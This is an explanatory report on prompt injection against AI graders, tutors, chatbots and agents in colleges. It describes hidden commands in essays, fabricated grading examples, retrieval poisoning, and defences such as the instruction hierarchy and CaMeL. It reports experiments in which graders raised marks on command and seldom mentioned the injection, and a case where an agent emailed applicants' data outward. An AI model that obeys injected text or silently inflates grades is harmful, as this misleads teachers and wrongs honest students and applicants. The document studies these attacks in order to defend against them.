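# How well AI tools used by colleges withstand users who try to manipulate their outputs

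## College AI tools and the people who can write into them

Colleges use artificial intelligence to grade essays, tutor students, answer enquiries, sort applications and do small jobs inside campus software. Most of the newer tools run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Much of the text they receive comes from people with a stake in the output, including students who want marks, applicants who want places and sometimes strangers who want students' money. Someone manipulates such a tool by wording or placing text so that the tool produces the result they want, regardless of what the college set it up to do.

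*When AI Is Fooled* (2025), a study by researchers at universities in Italy, Hong Kong and Kazakhstan, describes how students' writing can reach an AI tool through an ordinary exam. Students write their answers on computers with no internet connection and upload them to the university's e-learning platform. The teacher downloads the files, opens a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, and attaches one student's document to a message containing the marking criteria, the exam question, a sample answer the students have never seen, and a request to score the work. The assistant returns a grade from 0 to 12 and a short comment.

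The student in this story never uses the assistant or sees the teacher's prompt, but wrote part of the text the model received.

### What the model receives

A language model works on one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the sequence so far it computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The rubric and the essay are both among the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$.

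In a typical college tool, the sequence starts with the system instructions, which the tool's maker or the college writes once and the software places ahead of every conversation. A chemistry tutor's system instructions might tell the model to give hints and hold back full solutions. The user message, which is whatever the person types, comes next. The rest consists of documents, which can be attached files, web pages, emails or passages from a database. The software puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give system instructions more weight than a user's message, and a user's message more weight than a document. The training helps, but a model can still treat a sentence in a document as an order, because the markers are only tokens in the same sequence.

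In the exam, the rubric is in the user message because the teacher typed it there. A commercial grading product would more likely put it in the system instructions. In both cases, the model receives the essay and the rubric in the same stream of text.

The model may also read text that the teacher can't see, because it receives all the characters that software extracts from the file, including any hidden by formatting. The attacker in *When AI Is Fooled* needs no programming, only copy and paste and a word processor's formatting menu. If the teacher uploads the whole class's essays in a single conversation, the model reads them as one sequence, so an instruction in one file could affect other students' marks. The study therefore compares this workflow with marking each essay in a fresh session.

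Teachers may not catch a strange result. *When AI Is Fooled* predicts that they will check less as the comments become more plausible, especially when they have a lot of marking to do. No teachers took part in the experiments, so this prediction wasn't tested, though it is easy to believe.

### Direct and indirect, instruction and data

Untrusted text is any text a tool reads that neither the college nor the tool's maker wrote. The term does not imply that the writer is dishonest, and nearly every essay is both untrusted and harmless. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the writer's aim instead of the tool's task.

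The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, showing that text on a web page or in an email could steer an application built on a language model.

In a direct injection, the user types the text to the tool, as when a student talks an AI tutor out of its rule against full solutions. In an indirect injection, the text sits in a document, page or message that the tool reads, and the user may not know it is there. The exam essay is an indirect injection in which the teacher is both the user and the target. *Prompt injection*, a short reference entry for people who teach health professions, calls most well-designed systems "reasonably resistant" to crude direct attempts and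 treats the indirect form as the subtler problem. It cites no measurements for that ranking, which is best read as informed opinion.

Injections also differ in what the text contains. An instruction injection contains a command to the model, such as a sentence in an essay that tells the grader what mark to give. A data injection adds content that sways the result without giving a command, such as a hidden block of keywords in an application, copied from the programme's own description, or a web page that states a false deadline in the tone of an official notice. The entry on prompt injection covers only embedded instructions, which is a common way to use the term. The wider meaning, which includes data injections, is more useful for a college because a filter that looks for commands will miss a page that only gives the wrong date.

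Direct and indirect injections can each carry either instructions or data. The student who orders the tutor to hand over the solution makes a direct instruction injection, and the student who falsely tells it that they have already passed the module makes a direct data injection. An essay with a hidden command is an indirect instruction injection, and the page with the false deadline is an indirect data injection.

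No definition can completely separate data injection from legitimate writing. Many teachers advise students to use the rubric's vocabulary in their visible prose, but a student who pastes the same words where no human will see them is doing something else, even if the grader receives nearly identical text. Concealment is a decent but imperfect test of intent, because text descriptions of images for blind readers are also invisible on the page, and colleges want people to write them.

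Some teachers use the technique too, hiding keywords in a reading that students must summarise. A summary that contains the keywords suggests that the student gave the reading to a chatbot. *Prompt injection* points out that this "tripwire" is an indirect injection that the teacher aims at the student's AI. It argues that the student's trick and the teacher's use the same mechanism and differ only in authorisation and declared purpose, which academic integrity rules rarely address.

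### How a chatbot answers from college documents

A general-purpose model is not a reliable source for a particular college's housing application deadline. Enquiry chatbots and many AI tutors therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches passages from a document store, called the knowledge base, and gives them to the model along with the question. RAG works in four steps.

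1. Split. The software cuts the college's documents (web pages, handbooks, course notes) into passages, often a few paragraphs each.
2. Index. For each passage a separate model computes a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors beside the passages.
3. Fetch. When a question arrives, the software computes its vector in the same way and looks for the passages that lie closest.
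4. Answer. The software places the handful of best matches in the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes a reply from them.

A common measure of closeness in the third step is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and a passage's vector $d$:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the question and the passage are about much the same thing. The formula doesn't account for who wrote the passage, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. Designers can add such checks, for instance by restricting the index to pages from the registrar's office.

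Retrieval poisoning exploits this. The attacker adds or alters a document in the knowledge base, or on a page that the knowledge base copies, so that the tool gives the answer the attacker wants. The document must score high enough for the software to fetch it, and it must then influence the model's answer more than any correct passages fetched with it. It may contain a command, but it doesn't have to.

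Getting a document into an AI tool's knowledge base is harder at some colleges than at others. Few people can edit a twenty-page knowledge base maintained by one office. But one built by crawling the entire college website includes departmental blogs, student society pages, event listings and perhaps comments, which hundreds or thousands of people can edit.

### What turns a chatbot into an agent

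A chatbot's output goes to a person, who reads it and decides what to do. An agent is a model that can take actions through software. Its developers give it a list of operations, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or changing a record in the learning management system (LMS), the software that holds courses, submissions and grades. When the model's output names one of these operations in an agreed format, the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the task ends or the program reaches a limit.

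Suppose an administrator asks an AI agent to handle the morning's email, and the agent opens a message from a stranger. The model receives the stranger's words in the same input as the administrator's request, and it can send email. A hostile email can directly cause nothing worse than a bad summary from a chatbot, but it might cause this agent to send a message in the administrator's name. Nobody would review that message first unless the designers had added an approval step.

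Campus technology staff are already discussing this. CLAC's *The Autonomous Shift* (2026), a June 2026 conference session for liberal arts college technologists, listed help desks, IT operations, student services and writing study materials as uses for agents. It also noted that emails, documents and web content can carry injected instructions. *Guardrails for the Bots* (2026), a session from EDUCAUSE, the US association for information technology in higher education, describes agents as moving quickly from pilots into daily operation, with jobs such as scheduling and data retrieval. Its presenter works for Microsoft, which sells agents, so the claim about speed deserves some caution.

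### Who writes, and what they want

The answer to "who can write into it?" changes a good deal from one tool to the next.

| Tool | Who can write into it | What that person could gain | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader (a language model that scores work against a rubric) | The student whose work it scores; classmates, if the teacher marks a batch in one conversation | A higher mark, or a pass instead of a fail | Honest classmates; the teacher who signs off the grade; anyone who later relies on it |
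| Tutor | The student in the chat; authors of the readings and web pages it draws on | For the student, finished answers in place of hints; for an outside author, readers for a false claim or a link | The student, who learns less or learns something wrong |
| Enquiry chatbot | Anyone who can open the chat; anyone who can edit a page that its knowledge base copies | For the chatter, an embarrassing reply to share; for the page's author, a false fee, deadline or payment address that appears to come from the college | Applicants and students who act on the answer; the college's reputation |
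| Applicant screening | The applicant; referees; paid advisers who help with the application | A higher rank, an interview, a place | Applicants with equal or better records who lose the place |
| Agent in email or the LMS | Anyone who can send an email, post in a course forum or submit a file | Private data, a message under someone else's name, a changed record | The account holder; everyone whose data the account can reach |

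Behind the table are people with quite different aims, and a college that pictures only the cheating student will misjudge the rest.

A student who wants a better mark is trying to influence one result from one tool. The work carries the student's name and stays on the college's system, so anyone who inspects the file carefully can find the manipulation and start a misconduct case, which is a real deterrent. But the student has the advantage of knowing roughly what the rubric rewards and having access to the same kind of chat assistant that the teacher uses. Applicants are in a similar position, although a rejected applicant has less to lose than an enrolled student.

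An outsider who wants to mislead students doesn't need an account, and the college may never learn who did it. Outsiders usually can't see the tool's answers to other people, and they have to place text where the software is likely to fetch it. But one planted page about tuition payments could reach every student who asks the chatbot how to pay, and students will tend to trust the reply because the college's name is at the top of the window. This attack harms the students the tool is meant to help, whereas the student with the doctored essay is trying to fool the college.

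Curious users type odd requests into the enquiry chatbot to see what happens. The usual damage is a silly screenshot or the exposure of the system instructions. It would be a mistake to build a security programme around these users, but they do find and publish weaknesses, which people with worse motives may then exploit.

None of this shows how often anyone actually tries, which only measurements of real use can settle.

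### How widely colleges have deployed these tools

Adoption figures vary wildly depending on whether they count licences, trials or people actually using something.

The most useful figures on deployment by type of tool come from *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), a poll of US college technology chiefs conducted in March and April 2026 by the news outlet Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research. In the poll, 49% said their institution uses AI for chatbots and virtual assistants, 28% in admissions, 27% in the learning management system, 16% for tutoring and 12% for grading and assessment. Many of these uses will be trials, since 54% said their institution was at the stage of pilots and isolated projects. "Admissions" could cover anything from a chatbot for prospective students to a model that scores application essays.

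The sample is also small. Of 2,379 officers invited, 130 (6%) responded, and the stated margin of error is 8 percentage points. The 12% for grading amounts to about sixteen colleges. It seems safe to conclude little more than that chatbots are common and institution-run AI grading is still unusual.

EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, published in January 2026, asked employees about their own AI use, which can include things a chief technology officer may not know about, such as a lecturer pasting essays into a personal account. Of 1,960 respondents in autumn 2025, 94% had used AI for work in the previous six months, and 56% had used tools that their institution does not provide. Only 6% had used AI to screen applications, but 61% had used it to summarise long documents or meetings, which routinely involves giving a model text that other people wrote. These figures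 are self-reported, and they are weak evidence about grading because only 12% of respondents were teaching staff, compared with 39% who were managers and directors. One respondent said that AI is now so built into the school's ordinary software that it is hard to know when a suggestion comes from it.

Institution-wide licences give the largest numbers of people access to AI tools. In the technology officers' survey, 61% said their institution provides generative AI to students through such a licence, up from 27% a year earlier. In November 2026, LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the University of California was buying ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, for all its students and faculty. California State University, a separate system, already had it. Its renewed contract costs $13 million a year and covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000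 employees, according to Local News Matters (2026).

A licence gives people access to an AI tool but doesn't show that they use it. Roughly 47% of California State's staff and students have activated their accounts, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026), a student newspaper report that credits the news site EdSource. California State University's own survey, *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), drew 94,060 volunteers in autumn 2025. Among the students who answered, 84% used ChatGPT, but only about one in four reached AI tools through the institution. The university warns that volunteers may not be typical, but the gap is large and suggests that much student use happens in personal accounts, outside any settings or logs that the college controls.

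These counts barely cover agents. Flaherty and Custer asked technology officers about a list of uses that did not include them, though 35% of the officers rated investment in agents a high or essential priority, up from 28% the year before. People can also use agents that their college did not buy, in browsers that click and type on web pages for the user, and 26% of the officers agreed that such browsers had already become a serious privacy or safety problem at their institution.

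## Theory: why the weakness persists and what a design can guarantee

Prompt injections vary in wording but share a structure that a few symbols can describe. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) proposes a formal definition.

### A formal definition

Take the exam essay again. The teacher wants the model to do one job, which Liu and colleagues call the target task, $t$. It has a target instruction $s^t$ (the marking criteria, the exam question and the request for a score) and target data $x^t$ (the text of the essay). The software joins the two end to end, an operation with the symbol $\oplus$, and passes the result to the model $f$. If the essay is honest, the teacher gets back

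$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

which is a grade and a comment.

A dishonest student has another job in mind, the injected task $e$. It has an injected instruction $s^e$, such as an order to print something, and injected data $x^e$, such as the mark to print. The attack $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever method the student uses to work these into the essay, and it produces the compromised data $\tilde{x}$:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

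The crudest method adds the command to the end of the essay. Others add text suggesting that the marking is over or that the earlier instructions no longer apply.

The software then sends the model $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$. The attack succeeds if the response $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$ accomplishes $e$ instead of $t$. The student needs no access to $s^t$ or $f$.

This lets researchers count successful attacks. Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on ten models and seven tasks, then tried ten defences and found none sufficient. The preventive defences stopped too few attacks, made the model worse at its ordinary tasks, or both. Most of the detectors missed many compromised texts or flagged clean ones. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact numbers matter little now. But a general defence can also suit colleges badly. One of those tested paraphrases the data before the model processes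 it, and a teacher can hardly grade a student's writing after software has rewritten it.

Liu and colleagues' definition also excludes hidden data on its own, because it requires an injection to contain an instruction. An essay padded with hidden rubric vocabulary has no injected instruction $s^e$, so it doesn't count as an attack under this definition, even if the model gives the wrong mark while carrying out its target task. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving two of the same researchers, counts hidden data without a command as a form of prompt injection.

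### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. Suppose a web form lets staff look up a student by name. If the program inserts the typed name directly into a database command, someone who types database syntax into the name box can change what the command does. A parameterised query instead sends the command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT mark FROM results WHERE student = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value to search for, whatever characters it contains.

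The expression $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ looks much like the careless program, which raises the question of why nobody builds a parameterised query for language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection works because a database handles instructions and data differently, and software can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. At no point is the instruction fixed so that everything after it is treated only as data. He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection.

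David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that has more privileges than an attacker and is tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage that a confused one can do. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

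This argument from how models work is incomplete, because a model might still learn a dependable distinction that wasn't built in. Models learn many other distinctions that way. But attempts to teach models this one show how hard it is to get from a dependable distinction to a guaranteed one.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers described the best-known method in 2024. To teach a model to favour system instructions over user messages, and both over documents, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, generated training examples of two kinds:

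- Where a lower-ranked instruction agrees with a higher one, they trained the model to follow both. If the system instructions set up a car sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the assistant should speak Spanish.
- Where a lower-ranked instruction conflicts, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen that instruction, or to refuse if there was no way to proceed.

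For narrow jobs such as summarising or translating a text, they treated every instruction inside the text as a conflict. Grading belongs in the same group, since a grader has no reason to follow instructions in an essay.

The training improved the robustness of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. But it also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues conceded that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

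That concession follows from how training works. Let $p(\tilde{x})$ be the probability that the model carries out the injected task when it receives $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until $p$ is low on average over the training examples. A boundary like the database's would require $p(\tilde{x}) = 0$ for every $\tilde{x}$. Attackers can search beyond the training examples for the $\tilde{x}$ with the highest $p$, and a low average puts little limit on how high that is.

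Even a small $p$ adds up. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each hostile email succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent. But it explains why even a low success rate can worry whoever runs an agent with access to student records.

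*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and gives more weight during training to violations near the top. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies found that two well-known training defences either made the model worse at ordinary tasks or failed against strong attacks, including ones that adapt to the defence.

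The ranking also depends on how the tool's developer arranges the text. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task instruction and third-party text in separate messages. A teacher who pastes the rubric and the essay into one chat message gives them equal rank. The ranking only resolves conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't help when an essay contains hidden keywords but no command.

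### A planner that never reads and a reader that cannot act

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and to design the software so that little harm results. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works in enough detail to follow a college example through it.

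Suppose an administrator asks an agent to find the new exam room in the latest email from the exams office and send it to the course tutor.

1. The planner, a model with access to the administrator's request and a list of available tools, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the room, send the room to the tutor. It never sees the email.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
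3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, a second model with no tools. The reader returns a value, in this case a room number.
4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable and attaches tags that record where it came from and who may see it. The planner doesn't see the value either.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that inspects the call and the tags and then allows or blocks it. A policy might forbid sending student data to an address outside the college.

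An injection in the email can still fool the reader, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it can then change only the value of a variable. The tutor might get the wrong room, but the email can't make the agent forward the administrator's inbox, because the program has no line that does so.

This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which one of CaMeL's creators co-wrote, defines an agent as having it when the agent is confined to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. If the administrator had asked the agent to notify every student of any cancellation, a forged cancellation email could trigger that notice.

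The policies deal with attacks on the values a plan uses. If the plan had taken the tutor's address from the email instead of the staff directory, a hostile email could have supplied a different address without changing the plan. A policy that requires recipients' addresses to come from a trusted source would block the message.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists this design as one of six. All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The college examples in the table are illustrations.

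| Pattern | How it works, with a college example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. An enquiry chatbot links to one of forty approved pages. | Word a question so that the chatbot picks the wrong page |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An agent emails today's calendar to a named tutor. | Change the content of the email |
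| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted value, and a later step combines the values. A tool scores each application on its own. | Raise the score of the attacker's own application |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's output only as a labelled variable. An agent drafts a reply to an applicant. | Tamper with the draft, including with text that targets the recipient |
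| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL. | Change values that the program passes along |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer. A chatbot turns a question into a handbook search and answers from the results alone. | Influence which passages the search returns |

Guarantees of this kind are much stronger than anything training offers, but they make a system less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that current methods cannot secure a general-purpose agent and that no single pattern is likely to cover every threat. Asking a person to approve each action is a fallback, but they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

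### Where the guarantees stop

CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted. This suits an administrator's email agent, since administrators gain nothing by attacking their own inboxes, but not a tutor, whose user may want to break the rules. A student who talks a tutor into giving away a solution is instructing the planner directly, so separating the planner from the reader doesn't prevent this.

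Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list this among CaMeL's gaps. They add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final text it shows the user, so a summary of a hostile document can repeat the document's false claims or instructions. They also describe side channels, in which an outsider infers private information from, for example, how many times a program repeats a step. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose their own remedies, but the gap in output checking is easy to see from CaMeL's design.

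The policies have limits too. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it is awkward to express a rule about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security ticket that somebody must eventually resolve or escalate. Similarly, a college might want every query about a grade to end in a reply. Their extension checks the whole plan before it runs. People still have to write the rules, and Zhang and colleagues note that loose rules let attacks through while strict ones block legitimate work.

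Connecting several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. They planted a command in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, with the command still in it, into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated that request as its user's and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

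The researchers had switched off all policies, and a sensible policy might have stopped that email. On their wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the researchers' own fix, which carries untrusted values between agents in a separate channel. The last two rates differ little in practice, but a defence that rarely fails gives a weaker guarantee than one that cannot fail, and a college that links one vendor's admissions agent to another vendor's mail agent would get the weaker guarantee.

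### A grade has to depend on the essay

All these designs protect actions, but an AI grader mainly produces judgements. There is a simple argument that isolation can't protect a judgement from the material being judged, though no experiment has established this.

Isolation works by making something independent of the untrusted text. Let $a(x)$ be the set of actions an agent can take when the untrusted text is $x$. Control-flow integrity means that

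$$a(x) = a(x') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

or, in words, that no email can change what the agent is able to do. Now apply the same condition to the grade $g(x)$. If $g(x) = g(x')$ for every pair of essays, every student gets the same mark. A grader that met the condition would be perfectly secure and of no use to anyone.

The teacher wants a grade that depends only on the essay's merit. The interpreter can't enforce this because it relies on the model to measure merit. CaMeL's tags record where a value came from, so they can't distinguish a deserved 12 from one obtained by manipulation, since both come from the essay. A policy that blocked every number derived from an essay would block all grades.

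If CaMeL were used to grade the exam, its planner would write a program that opens the essay, gets a score from 0 to 12 from the reader model and enters it in the student's record. A command hidden in the essay couldn't make the agent send an email or access another student's record. But it could make the reader model return a 12, and the interpreter would enter that score, as the plan specifies.

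Published accounts of CaMeL's scope support this. Zhang and colleagues include CaMeL in a group of policy-based defences that they call "not applicable" to tasks such as résumé screening, because the attack takes place entirely within the model's input and output, with no external action to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own design. Their résumé screener assesses each résumé in isolation, so an applicant can't discredit rivals, but "malicious resumes can still boost their ranking".

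They find some comfort in the fact that an applicant could achieve the same by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. This offers a college little reassurance, because students are supposed to write better essays and the injection lets them avoid doing so. Where places are limited, moving one applicant up the list also pushes another off it, even if the tool scored the second applicant correctly.

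Isolation is still useful in a grader because a fresh session for each essay protects the other students' marks. The argument also applies only to text that the grade must depend on, and no grade needs to depend on words a human reader can't see. A tool that reads the page as it appears on screen can ignore hidden text without losing anything the student legitimately wrote, but visible text can still contain instructions meant to manipulate the grade.

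### Fixed scales and quoted evidence

The best reply to the argument is that a college can narrow the essay's influence without removing it, for example by restricting the output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend making the model that reads the essay return a number or an item from a fixed list wherever the task allows. If the only valid outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 12, the essay can't pass a link, a false comment or a further injection to the next step. But a student who cheats only wants a 12, which has to be a valid output so that honest work can earn it. Splitting the score across several criteria makes a crude attack easier to notice, since a weak essay with full marks for grammar looks odd, but an attack can still aim for the top mark on each criterion.

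A stronger safeguard requires the tool to support each score with a quotation from the essay, and uses ordinary software to check that the quotation appears in the visible text. This rules out invented evidence and gives the teacher something to inspect. But the software can't check whether the quotation justifies the score. If a model decides that, it is still judging the student's words by reading them, so the earlier argument applies. If the teacher decides, the teacher is the safeguard, and much of the time saved by using the tool is lost.

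Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise related doubts about quotation in a tool that summarises product reviews. People can learn which passages the tool tends to quote and write their reviews to match, and quotations in favour of one product don't explain why the tool passed over another. Similarly, an AI grader influenced by an injection can quote three good sentences from an essay accurately and leave out the errors, such as a wrong conclusion on the next page.

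The reply works best where the question has a definite answer. For a physics problem, the reader can extract the student's final number without seeing the answer key, and ordinary software can compare it with the key. A hidden command could make the reader return a different number, but this would help only a student who knew the right number and could have written it down. This check doesn't cover marks for the working, and an essay question has no key of this kind. In both cases, resistance depends on how a particular model handles a particular text, which researchers have to measure.

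## Experiments on AI graders

Two research groups measured this in 2026 and described their results in nearly opposite terms. In April, a team at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School wrote that leading models "largely resist" simple injections when they grade. In June, a team at Michigan State University wrote that AI graders "remain highly vulnerable". Both teams tested commercial models that a college could buy, using real people's writing. Most of the difference comes from what they tested and how they counted.

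### A quarter of a point out of ten

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade 144 papers. Half came from a University of Michigan collection of student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science. The other half were much longer professional research papers from SSRN, an online repository. The rubric had five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, each worth 0, 1 or 2, for a total out of 10. The researchers set the scale so that papers without an injection scored near the middle, leaving room for an injection to raise the score.

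The grader received seven versions of each paper, one clean and six containing a command to award full marks. The command was either a single sentence or a long paragraph that claimed authority over every other instruction, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The researchers ran every combination ten times because a model can give the same paper different scores on different runs. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 (in two settings), which were leading models at the time, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini for comparison. This produced 1,440 gradings for each model and version. The researchers' total of roughly 40,000 matches the number for the leading models alone, and GPT-4o mini adds about 10,000.

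Across the leading models, the injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The effect is statistically significant but too small for most students to risk a misconduct hearing.

The three models behaved differently, so their average may not predict how the one a college buys will behave. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely moved in any condition, and GPT-5.2's moved only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro gave the longer papers more than 10 extra percentage points when the long injection came at the beginning or in the middle, but none when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini's scores, by contrast, rose most when long injections came at the end, and went up by nearly 20 points on average. Checking only the last page of each file would therefore protect some graders but not others.

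Long injections had more than twice the effect of short ones on the leading models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

The leading models rarely mentioned an injection, even when it failed. They did so in only 1.4% of trials. This is partly because the long version told the grader not to mention it, and the models mentioned that version in 0.6% of trials. But they mentioned the short version, which contained no such request, in only 2.3%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, mentioned an injection in 0.1% of trials, so a teacher using it would get a fair grade and no hint that the student had tried to cheat. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having a second model review the transcripts when the stakes are high.

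They tested only simple commands in plain text, and warn that more sophisticated attacks may do better. The Michigan State team tried some.

### More than half the answers

*Important** You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions, mostly short-answer, with 100 student responses to each. Only the questions on artificial intelligence came from college classrooms. The rest of the material consisted of essays of 150 to 550 words by pupils in grades 7 to 10, and chemistry and earth science answers from elementary and middle schools. Responses were graded on a scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4.

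The attacker in this study is a student who adds one piece of text to an answer without having seen the question, the rubric or the model. The same text has to work on every question, a restriction that is realistic for an exam and fairly severe. The researchers tried three kinds of text.

- **Hand-written commands.** Each of five templates misinforms the grader about a different part of its job, such as the rubric or the role it is playing, in order to get full marks. An ordinary student could write one in a minute.
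- **Machine-refined commands.** A second language model writes a command, receives the scores that it produced on practice answers, and tries again. The researchers keep the version with the largest average gain. They refined it against one grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and then used it on all five.
- **Fabricated grading examples.** The student adds dozens of invented gradings in which answers earn full marks whatever their quality, each with an admiring explanation. There is no command at all, which makes this a data injection. It works by imitation, since many legitimate grading tools include real examples to show the model how strict to be.

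Fabricated examples add a lot of text. Anyone who looked at the length of the extracted text would notice thousands of hidden words in an answer to a three-mark question, but the grader in this experiment had no such check.

The success rate averaged 56.9% over all graders and question sets, but it varied widely between graders. With hand-written commands, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, raised the mark of every answer in all four question sets, by an average of 40% to 83% of the full scale. Gemini 3 Flash raised the marks of 84% to 91% of answers. Both kinds of command succeeded on fewer than 10% of the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded, but the fabricated examples succeeded on 20% to 72%, depending on the question set.

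The machine-refined commands did worse overall than the hand-written ones. Li and colleagues think this is because a grader returns only a number, so the attacking model can detect that an attempt failed but not why. Hiding the grader's reasoning may therefore slow down an attacker who refines commands over many attempts, but it doesn't protect against a student whose first attempt is good enough to work.

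### What counts as a success

The Wharton figure of 2.6 and the Michigan State figure of 56.9 measure different things. Suppose a tool grades $N$ answers on a scale of length $R$. Answer $i$ gets the mark $g_i$ when it is clean and $g_i'$ when it contains an injection. The attack success rate, as Michigan State defines it, is the share of answers whose mark goes up:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_i' > g_i)$$

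The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The average score improvement is the mean rise as a share of the scale:

$$\text{average improvement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i' - g_i}{R}$$

If an injection raises eight out of ten answers by one mark out of 20 and leaves the other two unchanged, the result can accurately be reported as a success rate of 80% (8 of 10 answers) or an average improvement of 4% (8 of 200 possible marks).

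The average improvement also depends on the grading scale. If the same eight answers rise by one mark on a scale from 0 to 3, the success rate is still 80%, but the average improvement becomes 8 out of 30, or about 27%. Most of the Michigan State questions use similarly short scales, so the smallest possible grade change is 25% or 33% of the scale. Wharton's 2.6 points is an average improvement on a ten-point scale.

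A success rate that counts any rise also counts luck. Suppose an injection does nothing, but the grader changes its mind about a proportion $c$ of answers whenever it marks them again, with rises and falls equally likely. The average improvement is then zero, but the success rate is

$$\frac{c}{2}$$

A grader that changes a fifth of its marks on a second pass would give a useless attack a success rate of 10%.

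Some of the Michigan State results look a lot like this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the college questions with hand-written commands attached, the success rate was 8.2%, but the average improvement was 1.9% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the school essays the figures were 9.0% and 0.4%. On the earth science questions the average mark fell by about 6% of the scale. It would be a stretch to call any of these attacks successful. Li and colleagues didn't report how much the marks for clean answers changed when the same answers were marked again, which would have measured $c$ directly. They ran every grading five times, so the data for that check probably exist.

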